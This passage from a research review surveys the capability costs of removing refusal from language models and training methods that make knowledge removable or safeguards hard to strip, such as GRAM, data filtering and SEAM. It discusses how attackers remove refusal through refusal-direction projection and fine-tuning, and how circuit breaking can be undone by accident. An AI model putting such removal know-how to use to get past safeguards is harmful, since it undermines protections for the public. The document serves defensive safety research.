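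A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought. A researcher could remove refusal from one copy of a model, make random changes of equal size to several other copies, and give every copy the same questions in both modes. If accuracy fell only with a chain of thought, and only in the copy that lost refusal, that would be good evidence that refusal and extended reasoning share some mechanism. The reasoning-model study had no random changes for comparison, so any change of that size might have caused part of the losses it found.

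### When safety training has already lowered ability

If safety training makes a model less capable, removing it might make the model more capable. Researchers call the capability lost to safety training the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or rises.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that accuracy dropped on three benchmarks when models received safety training after learning to reason. Training on plain refusals made the models safer than training on reasoned safe answers, but it also reduced accuracy more. The paper describes this trade-off as apparently unavoidable when safety training comes second. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that researchers should measure safety and ability together rather than assume a loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded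 Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce the loss and cites evidence that safety training with shorter chains of thought balances safety and ability better.

The safety tax can be consistent with the losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured, because suppressing a behavior is different from reversing the training that produced it. Suppose a model scores 60 on a reasoning test before safety training and 55 afterwards. Restoring the earlier weights would bring the score back to 60. Suppressing refusal in the trained model might leave most of the other effects of safety training in place and also disturb its reasoning, lowering the score to 50.

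Refusal can also come from sources other than safety training. Of the four reasoning models, only GPT-OSS-20B had documented safety training of its own. The other three learned from the outputs of larger models and may have picked up refusal from them. The capability losses measured in those three show the effect of removing refusal, but can't show the effect of reversing safety training.

### Shifts in unrelated attitudes

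Safety training can also change a model's answers on subjects unrelated to harmful requests. Developers often train models not to claim consciousness, partly because such claims can feed delusions in some users. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds. To estimate the effect of safety training, they compared the ordinary models with versions in which they had suppressed refusal. They also asked 500 people similar questions.

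| Does it have a mind? | Ordinary models | Refusal suppressed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural objects, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |

The ordinary models attributed much less mind to animals than people did, and suppressing refusal closed most of that gap. Kim and colleagues' description of the altered models as more human-like fits the results for animals and for a broad survey of values and religion. In the other three rows, the ordinary models' answers were already close to people's, and suppressing refusal moved them well away.

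Supernatural belief rose too, from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. The models' average answer on belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6. The size of the effect on belief in God is uncertain, because an earlier paper by the same team, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), reported an effect of 2.94 for the same three models. The earlier paper's estimate for animals, an increase of 1.62, is close to the later paper's.

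The intervention changed what the models said about minds but hardly affected their capabilities. Average MMLU accuracy was identical before and after, and scores on two tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe or want) did not change beyond the margin of error.

Suppressing refusal didn't significantly change the ratings for humans (7.00 before, 7.57 after). This is some evidence that it doesn't simply make a model agree with more statements, although the ratings were already high. Making random changes of equal size to the model would be a better test.

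Kim and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, which includes safety training. The angle between the model's directions for safety and for attributing minds widened from 100° to 110°, while the angle between its directions for safety and for theory of mind stayed at 86°. Such angles only weakly predict side effects, but this comparison doesn't depend on suppressing refusal. It suggests that the training itself linked attributing minds with unsafe answers. However, the comparison covers one model, and instruction tuning changes much besides safety.

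### Would the cost deter anyone?

None of these experiments examined the choices of people who might want to remove safety training, so the third step of the argument rests on reasoning alone. Removal can still be worthwhile to someone with a harmful request even if it makes the model less capable, because a weaker model that complies is more useful to them than a stronger one that always refuses.

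Whether a capability loss makes removing safety training pointless depends on the best alternative model. Suppose a model would score 80 on some dangerous task if it cooperated, and suppressing refusal lowers that score by 30%, the top of the typical range in the reasoning models. It would then score 56. If another available model without safety training scores 60, there is no reason to alter the first one. If the best alternative scores 40, the altered model is still a large improvement. A loss of one or two points, like those on MMLU, would almost never change the decision.

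To discourage misuse, the loss also has to affect something the person needs. Worse performance at competition mathematics matters only if the harmful task requires similarly long reasoning, and few people with a harmful purpose would care whether a model attributes minds to animals. Sycophancy could matter more, since a model that agrees with a mistaken plan is a poor adviser. But it would matter at least as much to legitimate developers who suppress refusal because a model declines too many harmless requests. The side effects may therefore discourage these developers more than they discourage people who want harmful answers.

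Average losses probably also overstate the deterrent to removing safety training, because someone who tries several interventions can keep the least damaged version. Nobody in these studies suppressed refusal in a model larger than 32 billion parameters, or compared an altered model's performance on dangerous tasks with that of the best model that never refused them.

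## How training determines whether a behavior can be removed cleanly

How much removing a behavior damages other capabilities depends partly on how the model learned it. In Wybitul and colleagues' six-model experiment, for example, gradient masking during training made unlearning biology less damaging. Developers who expect to remove something later can therefore prepare for it during training, and those who want a behavior to stay can try to make removing it more damaging.

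Separability is the degree to which removing a behavior leaves other abilities intact. Robustness is how hard it is to restore a behavior the developer removed, or to remove one the developer wanted to keep. A model can have one without the other. For example, if a model forgets virology and loses nothing else, but relearns virology after ten steps of further training, then virology was separable but its removal wasn't robust.

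### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Late training often changes little inside a model. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

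Models fine-tuned this way became bad at counting a's. When the learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability but made the models worse at counting b's. Simple probes could usually still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the added change a wrapper, meaning that the old ability keeps running and a few later components alter what the model does with the result. A higher learning rate sometimes changed the old ability itself.

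They found something similar in language models that write children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop. With one fine-tuning method, twists appeared in 12% of stories, the same share as for a model that had never learned to write them. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second. (Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from very few stories.)

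Removing a small behavior added late in training should do little damage, because it involves few weights and the model's other abilities developed before it, so they can't depend on it. These experiments show that the old ability returns quickly, but they didn't test whether undoing a wrapper harms unrelated abilities. Refusal is also usually added late, but the reasoning models that lost it generally scored lower afterwards.

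Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model on general text, froze its weights, and then trained a small LoRA adapter for each of several specialist subjects. An adapter is a separate set of weights whose output the model adds to its own. Deleting it restores the frozen model exactly, so it can't damage anything the model could do before adapter training.

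Safeguards added late in training are just as easy to lose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when they relate to hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, so a developer could remove this safeguard by accident.

### Giving each subject its own module

Roland and colleagues' main method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), separates subjects from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. Like selective gradient masking, it relies on an idea that *Gradient Routing* introduced, in which a developer decides which data can update which parts of a network.

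Each layer of a GRAM model has a large core MLP and a small extra MLP, called a module, for each dual-use subject (one with both beneficial and harmful uses). If h is the layer's input, the output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where E₁ is the first module and m₁ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training treats two kinds of text differently:

- For text on a dual-use subject such as virology, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token. Training always updates the module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time.
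- For general text, training always updates the core and the other shared weights. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.

To remove virology, a developer sets its m to zero or deletes the module.

Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio, which compares it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a kind of text only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The table shows results for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Filtering means training a separate model from scratch without the unwanted topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on those topics as uncertain as possible.

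| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Late adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even a model never trained on a topic has a ratio of 0.78 for it, because it learns most of the same language from other stories. Deleting a GRAM module therefore removed a topic about as completely as never training on it. The late adapters seem to have removed more, but their general model was also weaker, probably because part of a fixed training budget went to the adapters.

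A method can remove a behavior without damaging other capabilities and still leave it easy to restore. MaxEnt preserved the model's performance on general stories as well as filtering did, but brief retraining almost fully restored the removed topics.

The pattern was the same in an 800-million-parameter model trained on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM matched filtering in both the capabilities it kept and those it removed, and its performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. Retraining on about half a million tokens from each removed subject mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal but not GRAM's. In a few example sentences, deleting a module mainly worsened predictions of specialist words such as "fission" and left predictions of common words almost unaffected.

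### Raising and lowering separability

The most direct evidence that training determines whether a behavior can be removed cleanly comes from varying only how often text on a special topic updates the shared weights in the children's-story model.

| How often special topics update the shared weights | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
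| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The architecture and stories were the same in both rows. When special topics always updated the shared weights, much of what the model learned about them ended up outside the modules, so deleting a module removed less. Limiting those updates made the model worse at everything it kept, because the shared weights learned less from the special topics.

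The damage that deletion did to general ability also depended on how often a module was on during general training. When a random module was always on, deleting all the modules lowered the ratio for general stories to 0.79, because the core had come to depend on them. When a module was on only about half the time, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without one. Removing a component can therefore damage general ability simply because the component was always present while the rest of the model learned. If the same is true of refusal, removing it should do more damage the more training a model receives after learning it, though none of these studies tested this.

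Roland and colleagues ran each of these settings with three random seeds, which makes chance a less likely explanation than in the six-model experiment. But they measured only how well the models predicted text, so the experiments don't show whether a deletion damages specific skills such as arithmetic.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, increasing the training data along with the number of parameters. They kept the virology module and deleted the other three. General performance stayed close to an ordinary model's at every size, while the compute ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, while larger ones also learn details of each subject that can be learned only from text about it.

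The larger models also recovered less after retraining, partly because the test used the same amount of retraining data at every size while the original training data grew about a hundredfold. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes, which had only one run each. The ratios are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack.

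GRAM has its clearest advantage over filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering can't remove unlabeled text. GRAM trained on this text with every module on, and the relevant modules seem to have absorbed much of it, as in the experiments with selective gradient masking.

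Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model. It also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Never learning the capability

Filtering the training data leaves no capability to remove, but it may also discard useful text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on related text, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps.

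Removing a whole document from the training data because of a few sentences wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only the tokens about medicine while protecting the nearby subject of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and training either kept them as context without teaching the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder.

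In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the tokens made the model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, leaving the model about as good as an ordinary one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

Token filtering also preserved more biology ability for the same loss of medical ability. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods in models with 521 million parameters, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and measured how well the models predicted biology papers. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering still slightly reduced accuracy on biology exam questions, but not on questions in other subjects. Stricter filters made the models worse at everything.

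Filtering was also much harder to reverse than unlearning. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many retraining tokens to catch up with an ordinary model as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, selective gradient masking took seven times as many retraining steps to undo as RMU.

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of their defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

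Filtering may also be a poor way to remove a tendency. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of the training text teaches them. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require such facts, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models less resistant to attack after safety training. A developer trying to remove flattery would also struggle to decide which documents to filter out or which text to send to a module.

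### Tying safety to capability

Some researchers want the opposite of separability, so they train models in such a way that any attempt to make them harmful also makes them less capable. The self-limiting argument about safety training relies on this effect, and these researchers aim to produce it deliberately instead of hoping it occurs.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a model that is easy to adapt to legitimate tasks but so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would be better off starting from scratch. In a small test, the method largely prevented a text classifier from learning to identify people's gender, but the classifier could still learn to identify their professions. TAR adapts this approach to large language models. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier evaluations had found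 that it struggled to resist retraining and harmed other abilities.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, go further with a method called SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. One step of harmful training with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_a. For a small step, this changes the loss on harmless text by about

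−η(g_a·g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, g_a·g_b is negative, so the loss on harmless text rises. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine between the gradients as negative as possible. It also pushes the model further from giving harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. Finally, it trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

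Before any attack, SEAM had little effect on Llama-2-7B, which averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original model. Weak attacks left its abilities and refusals largely intact. After the strongest attack in the main comparison, the average score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. When Wang and colleagues left out the part of the objective that opposes the gradients, attacks no longer reduced the model's abilities, so that part seems to cause the collapse.

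The protection was weaker against harmful subjects that SEAM's training hadn't covered. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its average ability is above 30%. In this test, the mildest attack narrowly succeeded by that definition, producing a harmfulness score of 11.7% and leaving average ability at 49.7%. The same attack gave the unprotected model a harmfulness score of 27.1%.

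Wang and colleagues describe three related methods. CTRAP (2025) simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to produce a fixed output. SDD (2025) makes high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning. Token Buncher (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where an attacker rewards harmful answers instead of supplying examples of them.

### Objections to self-destructing models

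A defense against malicious fine-tuning could also interfere with legitimate fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues' tests of SEAM are fairly reassuring. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, the SEAM model was slightly better than the original on two and slightly worse on the other two. The largest loss was in school mathematics, from 18.8% to 17.3%. Fine-tuning on harmless questions that sound dangerous also reduced the SEAM model's mistaken refusals from 16% to 8%, without lowering its general ability.

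A few harmful examples in a developer's data may not trigger a collapse either. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures with up to 20% harmful examples. At 20%, the SEAM model's average ability was still 50.8%, and its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model.

These tests leave out legitimate work that relies mainly on harmful text, such as training a model to recognize threats or abuse. Such training might produce gradients like an attacker's, which could damage the model in the same way.

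An attacker could also try to defeat SEAM by training the model to keep its abilities while training it to give harmful answers. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood some attacks of this kind, but they leave it to future work to test attacks designed specifically to get around it. SEAM's objective also concerns only further training. Projecting out a refusal direction involves no training, so opposed gradients give no particular reason to expect the projection to cause a collapse.

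### The same property helps developers and attackers

Separability helps whoever wants to remove something from a model, whether that is a developer removing knowledge of dangerous viruses or an attacker removing refusal. If a developer trained refusal as an adapter on a frozen model and released both, anyone could remove the refusal by not loading the adapter, and the model would lose no capability.

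Developers and attackers remove different things at different times, which resolves part of this conflict. A developer can delete a virology module before releasing the weights, so attackers never receive it. Refusal must stay in the released model to be useful, so attackers can always try to remove it. Developers therefore have reason to make dangerous knowledge easy to separate and refusal hard to separate. Stripping refusals from a model that never learned the dangerous material also gains an attacker less, at least until they supply the material themselves.

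Data filtering and refusal training can work together in at least one case. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. Models trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, but didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. The filtered models were worse at telling one medical specialty from another, so this approach might not work if a developer wanted different rules for neurology and infectious disease.

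Making refusal inseparable also has a drawback for developers. If safety training goes wrong, for example by teaching a model to refuse harmless requests, the developer needs to correct it without losing capability. SEAM allowed this in one test, using training data that contained no harmful requests. Larger corrections might be harder, since a mechanism that resists attackers works the same way no matter who does the training.

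None of these studies combined the two designs by putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules and tying refusal to the capabilities that remain. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training the model to be an assistant would erode the separation between modules.
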